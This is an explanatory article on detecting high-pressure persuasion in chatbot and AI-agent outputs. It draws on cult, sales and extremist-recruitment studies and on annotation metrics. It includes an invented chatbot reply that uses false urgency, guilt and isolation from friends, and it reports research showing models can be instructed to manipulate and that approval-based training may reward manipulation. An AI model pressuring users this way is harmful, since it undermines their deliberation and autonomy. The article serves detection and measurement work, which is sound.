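# Detecting High-Pressure Persuasion in the Outputs of Language Models and AI Agents

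## What high-pressure persuasion is and what detecting it means

High-pressure persuasion is influence that limits a person's time, options or access to outside advice so that they deliberate less before deciding. Most people have encountered it from salespeople, and it recurs in accounts of how cults and extremist groups recruit. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also produce it, as can AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks and may write to people or other agents as they work. Researchers who try to detect it look for markers, which are features of the wording or course of a conversation that signal a pressure tactic, such as a false deadline.

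Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to join a twelve-week course in data analysis. An informative reply might be:

> I think it would suit you. It costs $900 and assumes you can already use a spreadsheet. The library runs a free course that covers about half the same material, so you could compare the two. Intakes are in March and June. Before you pay, it's worth talking to someone who has taken it.

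A pressing reply might be:

> This is the decision that separates people who make something of themselves from people who stay stuck. Either you join tonight or you go on making excuses. Places are nearly gone. Your friends will tell you to think it over, but they've never taken a risk in their lives, and I'd hate to watch you let yourself down again.

Both replies recommend the course. The informative reply gives the person things to check and plenty of time to check them. The pressing reply omits the price, the start date and what the course teaches. It presents two options as the only ones when others exist, which is a false dilemma. It treats a short course as if the person's whole life depended on it. This is an example of grandiose stakes, which means describing a person, idea or choice as far more important than the facts warrant. It also presses for an answer tonight, which is false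 urgency if nothing in the situation requires one by then. Finally, it uses guilt and includes a remark about the person's friends, whose advice might have slowed the decision.

### Between argument and threat

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) defines persuasion as influence on a belief or action that a person could, at least in theory, resist. The term covers both rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion works through the person's reasoning, by giving relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation bypasses or weakens that reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, which instils a false belief, is one kind of manipulation. Playing on someone's emotions is another, and it can influence them without making them believe anything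 untrue. Real conversations can mix rational persuasion with manipulation, as when a fitness coach cites the proven benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session.

Under this scheme, coercion is not a form of persuasion. Kiener's *Coercion* defines it as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions, as in the standard example of a robber who says "your money or your life." A threat proposes to make someone worse off if they refuse, so identifying one requires a baseline for comparison. Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article still shapes the debate, distinguished what would normally happen from what morally ought to happen, and the two baselines can give different answers. Suppose a seller announces that the price of a course will double at midnight. If the price would otherwise have stayed the same, a buyer who waits ends up worse off than they normally would.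 But the seller probably has no duty to keep the old price, so the buyer is probably no worse off than they morally ought to be. Few people would call this kind of pressure coercion.

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) groups definitions of manipulation into three rough families, which treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. On the pressure view, manipulation falls between rational persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts the most. An early example, from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, is a doctor who makes it clear that they will be upset if the patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced and could refuse, but takes the drug because refusing would be awkward. High-pressure persuasion exerts more pressure than this but falls short of coercion. It overlaps with trickery when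 the speaker invents a deadline or shortage, but it doesn't require deception.

A California case illustrates that last point. In June 1964 police arrested a schoolteacher, Donald Odorizzi, on charges that were dismissed the following month. Odorizzi said he had gone forty hours without sleep when the district superintendent and his school principal came to his apartment, urged him to resign at once, and told him there was no time to consult a lawyer. He said they warned that the district would otherwise dismiss him and publicise the arrest, so he signed. Fleming (1966), the appeal judge in *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District*, found no adequate claim of fraud. He also found no unlawful threat, because the district had a legal duty to start dismissal proceedings. But he allowed Odorizzi to sue for undue influence, which he described as "persuasion which overcomes the will without convincing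 the judgment", with high pressure as its hallmark.

Fleming also described how the officials could have made the same request fairly. They could have called Odorizzi to the office during working hours a day or two later, explained the law and mentioned resignation as an alternative, then told him he was free to take advice and answer the next day. He would have faced much the same choice, but with a night's sleep and a chance to consult a lawyer before answering.

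Some philosophers, including Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, hold that manipulation is hidden influence. The usual objection is that nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are hard to miss, yet most people still count them as manipulation. Such open pressure is easier to detect because it has to appear in the text to work, as with a demand for an answer tonight. A chatbot may steer a person just as well by leaving a free library course out of its answer, but then there is no pressing phrase to find. A search for pressure markers therefore covers only part of manipulation, though probably the part that leaves the clearest traces.

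### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues separate process harm, which manipulation itself does to a person's autonomy or thinking, from outcome harm, which follows from what the person then believes or does. Either can occur without the other. A chatbot could cause only outcome harm if it used good evidence to persuade someone to eat more healthily and the person then developed an eating disorder. The pressing reply could cause only process harm if it pushed someone into a choice that turned out well for them.

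El-Sayed and colleagues argue for paying more attention to the process of persuasion, partly because its outcomes vary with the person. Advice to count calories, for example, may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. They also think people agree more widely that manipulation is wrong than on which outcomes are bad.

That agreement is weaker among philosophers than they suggest. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation usually leaves the choice to its target, and so takes away less autonomy than critics suppose. Shlomo Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is typically bad, because so much ordinary tact depends on it. A friend might also manipulate someone into sticking to a decision to leave an abusive partner. Many people would accept that and still wish the friend had found another way, which suggests that the method matters even when the result is good.

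The law can use a different standard. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) points out that the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A company testing a model before release has no real-world outcomes to examine, but it can examine the model's behaviour. This is a practical reason to measure the process, whatever one's philosophical view.

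### Four claims a detector might make

Imagine that a detector flags the sentence "Places are nearly gone." The flag could support any of four claims:

- The marker is present: the reply contains an appeal to scarcity.
- The claim behind it is false: the course has plenty of places.
- The speaker aims at an effect: the chatbot produced the sentence in order to hurry the person.
- The sentence moved the listener: the person joined, or joined sooner, because of it.

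Text alone can show only whether the marker is present, and it may leave out much of the pressure. Fleming listed seven signs of what he called overpersuasion. Three are statements that the business must be finished at once, that delay will have terrible consequences, and that there is no time to consult anyone. A transcript might not record any of the other four, which are an unsuitable hour, an unusual place, several persuaders against one person, and the lack of an independent adviser.

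Judging whether a claim is false requires facts from outside the text. For example, someone has to look up how many places the course has left. Recognizing a false dilemma also takes outside knowledge, though it can seem not to, because any reader knows there are alternatives to joining tonight and making excuses. In an unfamiliar field, the reader may not have that knowledge. When a patient hears that there are only two treatments, the claim may be a pressure device or it may be true.

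A system's aims are even harder to detect. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a system's incentive from its intent. An incentive exists when a behaviour would earn the system more reward during training. A system has intent, in the paper's sense, only if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves some objective. A chatbot selling a course might write "places are nearly gone" merely because sales copy in its training data is full of such lines. A single message can't show whether it is planning, but one way to investigate is to change the circumstances and see how it responds. If the person replies that they checked and the course is half empty, and the chatbot then switches to guilt, planning becomes a more plausible explanation.

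Philosophers disagree about whether a system needs intentions to manipulate someone. Some would say it does, while others drop the requirement or define manipulation as carelessness about whether an influence gives the person good reasons. A definition based on how the influence affects a person's reasoning can be applied without settling questions about the machine's mind, which helps anyone who only has its outputs.

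Even for coercion, Kiener notes, theorists disagree about whether a failed attempt counts. Researchers measure a model's attempts separately from their effect on the listener. Propensity is how often a model produces a marker under stated conditions, and efficacy is how far its messages change what people believe or do. Akbulut and colleagues measured both in conversations about public policy. When they instructed a model to use specific manipulative cues, 30.3% of its responses contained at least one. When they gave it the same kind of covert goal without that instruction, 8.8% did. The two versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their beliefs, signed a petition or donated money. A high count of markers therefore doesn't establish that they influenced anyone.

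### When the urgency is real

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that their father has crushing chest pain and a numb arm. A good reply is "Call an ambulance now. Don't wait to see whether it passes." This reply has the form of high-pressure persuasion, since it demands immediate action, dwells on the danger of delay and leaves no time for a second opinion. It is also exactly what the person needs to read, because the illness really does limit the time to act, whereas in false urgency the speaker invents the limit.

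One test for high-pressure persuasion, drawn from an old case that Fleming quotes, *Moore v. Moore*, is what harm a delay would do. The answer depends on the situation. In that case, members of a dead man's family approached his pregnant widow within two days of the funeral and persuaded her to sign away her interest in his estate. The court reasoned that she could fairly assume the business was urgent, since they had come at such a time. In fact it could have waited for weeks "without injury to anyone". Appeals to fear can be tested in a similar way. On one account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, manipulation tries to produce emotions that don't suit the situation. Alarm is appropriate for chest pain, for example, but not for a course with another intake in June.

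Written criteria don't always include this test. Akbulut and colleagues define false urgency or scarcity as pressuring a person into decisions or actions "by emphasising a limited timeframe or creating a sense of scarcity". Despite the name, this wording doesn't require the timeframe to be false, and the ambulance reply could arguably fit it. Their definition of an appeal to fear does require that the speaker exaggerate a danger or make one up. Annotators can apply the urgency definition from the text alone, but they may flag good advice. The fear definition avoids that problem, but to apply it annotators must know how large the danger really is. The looser urgency definition probably does little harm when the subject is rail funding, but it could do a lot when the text comes from a health chatbot.

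Some cases are hard to judge even when the facts are known, and checking each sentence for truth would miss the problem. A seller who will in fact double the price at midnight is telling the truth about the deadline, and the buyer does have a reason to hurry, but the seller created that urgency. Odorizzi was in real danger of dismissal, but he did not need to resign that same day.

### How researchers measure it

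Reading thousands of replies by hand is slow, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that labels or scores text according to written criteria. For example, the judge might be given a definition of false urgency and a few examples, then label each reply yes or no. Many tests also use a simulated user, a language model that plays the human side of a conversation. This is cheap and exposes nobody to manipulation, but simulated users may behave differently from people. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their human participants with simulated ones, the share of responses with manipulative cues under explicit instruction rose from 30.3% to 64.5%. They think this is probably because the simulated participants behaved differently in conversation.

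A detector's precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and its recall is the share of real cases it catches. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies contain a false deadline, and a judge flags 60 replies, 40 of them correctly. Its precision is 40 out of 60, or 67%, and its recall is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Both figures depend on the test material. The judge Akbulut and colleagues used had a precision of 0.928 on clear examples and 0.699 on a set full of borderline ones.

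"Correct" here means that the label matches what human annotators decided, so it matters whether the humans agree with each other. Raw agreement can flatter them. If two annotators each mark 10 replies in 100 as pressing, and only 5 of those are the same replies, they still agree on 90 of the 100, because most replies are so plainly harmless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance, and divides by the most that the annotators could have gained over chance:

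κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Two annotators who each say yes a tenth of the time would agree by chance in 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 of cases. If they actually agree in 0.90 of cases, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Some studies instead report Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic that also works with more than two annotators.

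Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model toward responses that people, or a model of their preferences, rate higher. Typically, people compare pairs of responses and pick the better one. A reward model learns from those comparisons to predict which response raters prefer, and its scores are used to train the chatbot. Raters usually judge a reply by how it looks when they read it, long before anyone has paid for a course and regretted it. Carroll and colleagues warn that a system trained on human approval may learn to manipulate people because manipulation can earn approval.

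## The markers described in studies of cults, hard selling and extremist recruitment

The markers in the pressing reply about the data course are much older than chatbots. Psychiatrists and psychologists described them in cults, consumer psychologists found them in selling and fraud, and scholars of terrorism found them in extremist propaganda. Most researchers who studied cults wanted to know how a group gains control of someone's whole life over months, whereas a salesperson may need someone to agree only once. The lists from these fields overlap, but each includes markers that the others leave out.

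### Cults

The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton studied "thought reform", the political re-education that the Chinese Communists carried out after taking power. *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (Lifton, 1961) sets out eight themes that he found in thought reform, so that readers can judge how closely any other environment resembles it. The themes describe a whole way of life, but each can also appear in what people say. Apart from "bourgeois mentality", which is Lifton's, the phrases in quotation marks below are invented illustrations.

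- Milieu control is control over what people see, hear, read and say, and eventually over what they let themselves think. Lifton considered it the basis of everything else. It might sound like "Don't read what former members write. They're bitter."
- Mystical manipulation means steering people's feelings and behaviour so that the results seem spontaneous, all in the name of a higher purpose. "It's no accident that you found us." Anyone who questions the purpose looks selfish or petty.
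- The demand for purity divides the world into absolute good and absolute evil. Nobody can meet the standard, so everyone feels guilty, and the group decides whom to forgive. "If you really cared, you wouldn't need a weekend off."
- The cult of confession makes people expose their private thoughts and failings, including some they have to invent. "You're still holding something back from us."
- The sacred science is a doctrine that the group treats as both holy and scientifically exact, which makes a critic immoral and unscientific at once. "The science proves it. Only your ego is arguing."
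- Loading the language packs difficult questions into short, final-sounding phrases, which Lifton called thought-terminating clichés. Chinese reformers used "bourgeois mentality" to dismiss a wish for self-expression or for balance in political judgement.
- Doctrine over person means that when someone's experience conflicts with the doctrine, they must doubt the experience. "You weren't unhappy. You were resisting."
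- The dispensing of existence draws a line between people who have a right to exist and people who don't. Even without violence, a member may come to feel that life outside the group is no life at all. "There's nothing for you out there."

Lifton thought some of these markers also appeared outside extreme groups. He wrote, for instance, that every system of belief depends on some loaded language, and that thought reform used far more of it.

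Margaret Singer, a Berkeley psychologist who interviewed many former cult members, was more interested in the conditions that make such a process work, and listed six in *The process of brainwashing*. The group keeps the person unaware that it is changing them, controls their time and surroundings, and makes them feel powerless and dependent. It suppresses their old behaviour, teaches them new behaviour, and gives them a closed system of ideas that allows no criticism. Singer's table matches most of these conditions to Lifton's themes, but shows no match for keeping the person unaware. Lifton thought the controllers saw no need to hide what they were doing, while Singer considered concealment the key to success. If she is right, some of the worst pressure may involve few open demands.

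She also stressed small steps. One of her examples is a young man who went to a lecture and saw a row of shoes along the wall. A woman nodded at his, so he took them off. Everyone spoke softly, so he lowered his voice, and during the talk he kept his questions to himself. When his hosts invited him to another lecture, he said no, and two men hurried him out of a back door so that the others wouldn't hear. None of the steps before his refusal would look like pressure in a transcript, and most wouldn't appear in one. Singer insisted that cult leaders need no drugs or secret methods, only "words and group pressures". A chatbot can use the same words, but it usually has no group to add pressure.

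Steven Hassan, a former member of the Unification Church, built on Lifton, Singer and others to produce a longer checklist. In *The BITE Model*, he sorted methods of control into behaviour, information, thought and emotion. He thinks a group needs to show only a few major behaviours under each heading, and he asks whether the overall effect is dependency and obedience. Freedom of Mind's *BITE model* (2023), a summary from Hassan's organisation, treats some methods as universal, including deception, teaching people to distrust critics and former members, and making them afraid to question or leave. According to Freedom of Mind's *BITE Model of Authoritarian Control Handout* (2024), the promises and hype come first, and the control follows "one small step at a time".

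In the 1980s Singer also chaired a task force of the American Psychological Association. In *Report of the Task Force on Deceptive and Indirect Techniques*, Singer, Goldstein and colleagues (1986) came close to proposing the kind of detector that researchers now build. They arranged methods of influence on a scale from a therapist's reflective listening to physical restraint and forced public confession. They suggested that an observer could classify each interaction at a three-day workshop and then profile how often each kind occurred, though the only profile they offered was hypothetical. They also assumed that manipulative techniques reduce freedom partly by making people see fewer options than exist, as a false dilemma does.

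### Selling and fraud

Singer and colleagues left out street hustles and one-off sales tricks, which they regarded as a matter for the criminal courts. The usual starting point for studying those is the work of the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who went undercover in sales training to see how professionals get people to agree. His book *Influence* (1984) explains most of their methods by six ordinary habits. People tend to return favours, stick to what they have already said or done, copy others, agree with people they like, defer to authority and want what is scarce. These habits usually serve them well. A restaurant full of locals, for example, probably is good. A dishonest seller fakes the cues that trigger these habits, such as by claiming that only two places remain on a half-empty course or by putting a meaningless countdown timer on a website.

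The habit of consistency takes longer to exploit. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly road-safety sign on their front lawns. Of those asked without an earlier request, 17% agreed, compared with 76% of those who had agreed about two weeks earlier to display a tiny safe-driving sign. Cialdini describes a version from car showrooms. The dealer offers a very good price, lets the customer fill in the forms and perhaps take the car home overnight, and then pretends to discover a mistake in the price. By then the customer has thought of other reasons to want the car, and often pays the higher price.

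In a hard sale of the data course, the seller might praise the caller's ambition, offer a free career assessment, and ask whether they want a better job, to which almost everyone says yes. The caller fills in a short application "just to see". The seller announces that the college has accepted them, mentions the price for the first time, and offers $200 off if they pay tonight. When the caller wants to talk to their partner, the seller asks whether they always need permission. Only the discount and the remark about the partner would stand out if someone read the sentences separately, but the other steps matter because they make it awkward for the caller to stop.

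Frauds follow similar scripts, but often use more fear. *Understanding Scam Victims* (Frank Stajano and Paul Wilson, 2011) analyses tricks that the presenters of a BBC programme tried on the public, and draws out seven principles. One is that people reason less when they must decide quickly, so hustlers hurry them. Another is that once a hustler has drawn victims into something shady, they won't want to tell the police. In a common telephone fraud, the caller claims to work for the bank's security team, tells the customer that thieves are emptying their account, and gives them minutes to move the money to a "safe" one. The caller also says that staff at the customer's branch might be involved and mustn't be told, which cuts the customer off from the people most likely to recognise the trick.

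*On Resisting Social Influence* (Andersen and Zimbardo, 1979) drew on con men, cultists and "super-salesmen", and some organisations have fitted more than one of these descriptions. Singer and colleagues traced a line of commercial "awareness trainings" back to a course started in the early 1960s by William Penn Patrick, the owner of a cosmetics company. A session cost $1,000 and was compulsory for anyone who wanted a management job in the company. In later trainings by other firms, leaders told paying customers that their lives weren't working, taught them a new vocabulary and urged them to recruit their friends. Customers also promised to keep the content secret, so newcomers couldn't find out what they were buying.

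American law has one remedy for hard selling that doesn't require anyone to detect it. The Federal Trade Commission's Cooling-Off Rule, in force since 1974, gives people three business days to cancel most purchases of $25 or more made at home, or of $130 or more made at a temporary venue such as a hotel room. The seller must tell them about this right and give them a cancellation form. Buyers don't have to show that the seller lied or pressured them. The rule gives them some of the time that Fleming thought the officials should have given Odorizzi. But it doesn't cover sales made entirely online or by phone, so someone who bought the course from a chatbot would have to rely on other protections.

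### Extremist recruitment

In *The Social Construction of Extremism*, J. M. Berger (2024), who studies extremist movements, analyzed the structure of their propaganda using a method adapted from the work of Haroro Ingram. He identified passages that describe four things: the in-group, to which the propagandist claims to belong; the out-group, which the propagandist excludes; a crisis blamed on the out-group; and a solution, which is hostile action against the out-group. He did this mainly by careful reading. He also used software that counts words and finds common pairings, but only as a guide, partly because some of the texts were too short for it.

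In this scheme the crisis always requires the in-group to act immediately and to keep acting indefinitely, so a follower of an extremist movement may never see events disprove the emergency. A seller's deadline passes, and a customer can wait to see what happens to the price.

*A Paler Shade of White* (Berger, 2021) examined *Siege*, a neo-Nazi book of more than 160,000 words that James Mason compiled from his newsletters of the 1980s, and found that it consists overwhelmingly of complaints about white people rather than about the movement's enemies. Mason attacked white people, including most leaders of his own movement, as complacent and complicit. He used their supposed failure to argue that gradual and political change couldn't work, so followers should hasten the collapse of society instead. Ruling out the alternatives one by one until a single option remains has the effect of a false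 dilemma, but Mason does this over the whole book, so no single sentence has to contain it.

Attacks on bystanders lead easily to the claim that nobody can stay neutral. Berger uses the term "ineligible in-group" for people who qualify as members by race or religion but whom the movement rejects for their beliefs or actions. Berger's *Anatomy of Extremism* gives the example of Sunni Muslims who opposed the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. The organisation claimed to represent Sunnis, yet it massacred these opponents on the principle "nine bullets for the traitors, one for the crusader". In its English-language magazine in 2015, it looked forward to the extinction of the neutral ground, which it called the "grayzone". "If you're not with us, you're against us" is a much milder version of the same claim and is common in ordinary arguments.

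Berger argues that extremist ideologues expect their readers to think, and that even explanations that blame everything on one cause are not simple. He disputes the conventional view that extremism appeals to people by simplifying the world and saving them mental effort. If he is right, a movement can restrict its followers' conclusions without making them think any less. A detector that looked only for slogans would miss the long arguments in a book like *Siege*.

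### Twelve markers

The table combines markers from the three traditions. "Selling" includes fraud, and the examples are invented. Two of the markers, false urgency and appeals to fear, are also among the eight cues that researchers at Google DeepMind used.

| Marker | Definition | Example | Traditions | Innocent use of the same form | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False dilemma | Presenting two options as the only ones when others exist | "Either you join tonight or you stay stuck." | Cults, extremism | "You can take the 9:15 or the 10:15," when no other trains run | One sentence |
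| False urgency | Pressing for a quick decision when nothing in the situation requires one | "I need your answer in ten minutes." | Selling, extremism | "Applications close at noon," when they do | One sentence |
| Grandiose stakes | Describing a person, idea or choice as far more important than the facts warrant | "History will remember what you do tonight." | Cults, extremism | "This operation could save your sight." | One sentence |
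| Guilt | Making refusal or doubt feel like a moral failing | "After all we've done for you, you want to think it over?" | Cults, selling, extremism | "You promised your daughter you'd be there." | One sentence |
| Appeal to fear | Exaggerating or inventing the danger of refusing or leaving | "Everyone who leaves us falls apart." | Cults, selling, extremism | "Stopping these tablets suddenly can cause seizures." | One sentence |
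| Us and them | Dividing people into a good group and a hostile or worthless one | "We see the truth. They want you asleep." | Cults, extremism | "We play them on Saturday, and we can win." | One sentence |
| Thought-terminating cliché | Closing a question with a stock phrase | "That's just your old mindset talking." | Cults | "Better safe than sorry," about a seat belt | One sentence |
| Unquestionable authority | Claiming a status or certainty that leaves no room for questions | "Our founder proved this. Doubt only shows how little you know." | Cults, selling | "The fire officer says we have to leave the building." | One sentence |
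| Social pressure | Using other people's agreement to make refusal uncomfortable | "Everyone else at your table has signed." | Cults, selling | "Most people your age have this screening test." | One sentence |
| Isolation | Cutting a person off from other advice | "Your sister wouldn't understand," then the same about a friend and a doctor | Cults, selling | A judge tells jurors not to discuss the trial | Conversation |
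| Flattery followed by demands | Praising someone, then treating the praise as a reason to comply | "You're the most gifted person here," then "Someone like you should give more" | Cults, selling | A teacher praises an essay, then suggests a harder course | Conversation |
| Growing commitment | Starting with a small request and raising it step by step | "Just come to dinner," then a weekend, then a month | Cults, selling | A physiotherapist adds exercises each week | Conversation |

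Markers that show only across a conversation are harder to score. A single warning about a sister may be good advice, but finding a reason to dismiss each person who disagrees is isolation. To detect growing commitment, a judge has to put the requests in order, note what the person has already agreed to, and see how the speaker reacts when the person hesitates. A physiotherapist also asks for more every week, but the patient knows the plan from the beginning and can stop without reproach.

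The traditions also differ in speed. Singer and Hassan describe gradual change in cults, while sellers and extremists press for immediate action. A detector that relied on hurried language would probably do better on a sales call than on a cult's first invitations, which may be friendly and unhurried.

The table has no row for two important ideas from the cult literature, confession and Singer's hidden agenda. Confession is left out because doctors and friends also ask about people's private lives. The pressure comes later, if the speaker uses the answers against them, and then it usually looks like an appeal to guilt or fear. The hidden agenda is left out because there is no particular phrase to look for.

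### The dispute over brainwashing

The Unification Church, founded by the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon in 1954, often used flattery. The Spectator (1984) reviewed a book by the sociologist Eileen Barker, who had attended the church's workshops. Members in Liverpool told her that she had a beautiful nose, and members in San Francisco gave her a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend". The reviewer noted that guests were never alone. The reviewer thought the church used the same techniques as any salesman, on a larger scale, and that they worked a bit, but not very well.

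That last judgement rests on Barker's figures. She counted people who never joined, whereas much of the writing on cults starts from people who joined and later regretted it. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, Barker (2011) recalls taking about two years to begin the study on her own terms, which included independent funding and a full list of British members so that she could pick interviewees at random. She lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time and held interviews that usually lasted eight hours or more. She also followed more than a thousand people who had agreed to attend residential workshops around London in 1979. Ninety per cent didn't join, and most of those who did had left of their own accord within two years. According to The Spectator, 4% were full-time members two years later. A smaller American study by Galanter, of 104 potential converts, had very similar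 results.

Barker concluded that the church's techniques were neither irresistible nor irreversible. This is strong evidence against the popular idea that brainwashing could turn almost anyone into a helpless follower in a weekend, but much weaker evidence about whether the techniques had any effect. Some recruits might have joined after reading a leaflet, while others might never have joined without the compliments and constant company. Distinguishing these groups would require giving similar people the same teaching without the pressure, not just counting who joined and left. Barker (2018), in *The Unification Church*, thinks the teaching itself drew a considerable number of recruits, and that critics have often ignored this.

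Singer replied that thought reform doesn't work on everyone, that groups differ, and that more people give in when the pressure is better organised. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a low rate of joining can always be blamed on badly organised pressure. Other defenders have argued that 4% is impressive for so short a workshop, compared with the roughly 1% of people who came forward at the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies and then went home to their families and jobs. The comparison is weak, because someone who agrees to a residential workshop has probably already shown more interest than an average member of a stadium crowd.

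The argument also extended to Barker's funding. *Cults in our Midst*, by Singer and Lalich, cites a 1989 news story reporting that the Unification Church had funded Barker's book and that she admitted it had paid her expenses at 18 conferences. Barker says that the Social Science Research Council, a British public funder, paid for the study, and BRIN, a catalogue of British data on religion, lists the council as the sponsor of her surveys. Readers may still worry about the conference expenses, but paying those is different from paying for her results.

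Meanwhile Singer's task force had sent its report to the American Psychological Association. Thomas (1986), in *APA Memorandum on Brainwashing 1986*, recorded that most members of the responsible board thought the report was good, though some had mixed feelings about its narrow scope. Five months later the board rejected it. In the American Psychological Association's *Final Report of the Task Force* (1987), a short memorandum with two outside reviews attached, the board wrote that the task force's report lacked scientific rigour and even-handedness. One reviewer, Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi, thought that "brainwashing" explained nothing and that psychologists should admit how little they knew about such techniques. The other, Jeffrey Fisher, complained that the field had no good data and that the report's evidence couldn't support its conclusions. He added that the report itself sometimes seemed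 to use deceptive and indirect persuasion, and objected to its "emotional scare tactics".

Opponents of the theory have often treated this memorandum as a verdict on the whole subject. *Mind Control in New Religious Movements*, an article from the International Cultic Studies Association, disputes that reading. It quotes a claim on the website of CESNUR, an Italian centre for the study of new religions, that the board had found mind control theories to be outside accepted psychological science. The board actually wrote that it lacked enough information to take a position, which leaves the theory unproven but not refuted.

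The task force had admitted many of the problems itself. Singer and colleagues wrote that no reliable data allowed a comparison between harm in religious cults and harm in mainstream society, and that all the studies they had reviewed were seriously flawed. Clinicians saw people who had come for help, while other researchers relied on volunteers from groups that wanted to make a good impression, so their results differed. In one study, 36% of 66 former Unification Church members reported serious emotional problems after leaving. In another, 42 Hare Krishna members in Melbourne scored within the normal range on a battery of psychological tests. Singer and colleagues had no in-depth study of randomly chosen groups to draw on, and suggested conducting one with ten to fifteen groups.

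Some families acted on the strongest version of the theory, and overestimating the power of persuasion harmed them. They paid "deprogrammers", sometimes tens of thousands of dollars, to kidnap their adult children and lock them up until they renounced the group. In 1987 a court convicted a committee member of FAIR, an anti-cult organisation founded in England, of kidnapping and injuring a 32-year-old Scientologist. Barker points out that most of these converts would probably have left on their own, and that many went back more fanatical than before and no longer trusted their parents.

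### Armies, convents and campaigns

An army would score high on these lists. Basic training controls recruits' time, sleep, clothing and contact with home. Instructors punish old habits, teach a private vocabulary and divide the world into comrades and enemies, and leaving without permission is a crime. A convent might score nearly as high, since a nun gives up her property, obeys a superior and goes to confession. An election campaign's fundraising email can contain a crisis, an enemy, a midnight deadline and a hint that anyone who doesn't vote is helping the other side.

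Introvigne argues in *The Truth Please About Steven Hassan* that the BITE model's indicators are broad enough to fit many religious, political or corporate groups. Introvigne, who founded CESNUR, is a partisan in the dispute, but Lifton had given a similar warning. He wrote that "facile comparisons can be misleading", because many fairly moderate environments show some signs of totalism and no environment ever achieves it completely.

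Psychiatric Times' *Putting the New Framework into Practice* (2022) reported that the four BITE components reduce to nearly one factor, authoritarian control, which means that high ratings on one component tend to go with high ratings on the others. This suggests that the checklist measures something consistently, but not that cults score higher on it than armies do. To test that, researchers would have to score both with the checklist, ideally from descriptions that don't reveal which is which.

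How people enter and leave may distinguish these cases. A volunteer usually knows that they are joining an army and roughly for how long. Catholic canon law requires at least a year as a novice and three years of temporary vows before a nun can take permanent ones, which is the opposite of false urgency. Singer's criterion of a hidden agenda would exclude both cases, but it would also exclude a salesperson who applies pressure openly. Singer and colleagues added that older religions, unlike many new ones, have institutions that hold them to account. Lifton thought that even an environment close to totalism could be unusually valuable if it kept alternative paths open.

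Another worry is that these labels merely express dislike. In *Constructing cultist mind control*, Robbins quotes the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz's remark that people reserve "brainwashing" for influence they disapprove of. In *A critique of brainwashing claims*, Richardson thinks the idea appealed to people who found it hard to accept that young Westerners would choose to reject their own culture. Both have a point, but a description can be accurate even when the person giving it disapproves. An observer can record that a group tells recruits to stop seeing their families without judging its theology.

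Berger tries to avoid the problem by defining extremism without reference to a movement's popularity. He counts a movement as extremist if it believes that its in-group can never succeed or survive without hostile action against an out-group. This covers the Nazis before and after they took power, as well as the defenders of racial slavery in the United States, whose views much of white society shared. In *Books by J.M. Berger*, he also stresses that most broad identities, such as being Christian or Muslim, are not extremist. An ordinary election campaign has opponents, a crisis and a proposed solution, but it only needs its opponents to lose the vote. People will still disagree about what counts as hostile action, but they can point to what the movement proposes as evidence.

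The comparison with armies and convents suggests three things to check in a chatbot's replies besides the markers: whether the user knows what they would be agreeing to and what it costs, whether they can get advice from someone else, and whether the chatbot accepts a refusal. The informative reply about the data course states the price and suggests talking to a former student. It could recommend the course much more warmly and still do both.

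## How reliably the markers can be found in written text

Markers are useful for detection only if different readers find them in the same places. Most evidence on whether they do comes from research on propaganda in news articles. Computer scientists working there have organised public competitions, called shared tasks, to build software that reproduces the labels people have given to a set of texts. The labels include several markers of high-pressure persuasion, sometimes under other names, such as "black-and-white fallacy" for a false dilemma.

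### Propaganda in news articles

In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019) built the first corpus of this kind from 451 articles, most from outlets that a media-rating site had classed as propagandistic. Early trials with crowdsourced labels went badly because people seldom recognised propaganda for views they shared, so the researchers hired professional annotators to mark the exact words where each of eighteen techniques appeared. The work took 395 hours, with two annotators reading each article separately and then meeting with a third person to settle a final version.

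Annotators working separately agreed poorly. The two pairs scored 0.24 and 0.28 on gamma, which compares both the marked passages and their labels and equals 1 when they match perfectly. The annotators rarely gave different labels to the same words. More often, one of them had missed something, and after discussion the team kept 53% of the instances that only one person had marked. A detector that disagrees with a single annotator may therefore be right.

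For the first SemEval competition on the subject, Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues (2020), in *SemEval-2020 Task 11*, extended the corpus to 536 articles and reduced the labels to fourteen. Teams could enter software that found the propaganda passages, software that named the technique in a passage it was given, or both. The organisers scored the entries by F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high:

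F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, a judge with 67% precision and 80% recall has an F1 of 0.73. The best entry for finding passages scored 0.52, even with credit for partial overlaps. The best entry for naming techniques labeled 64% of passages correctly.

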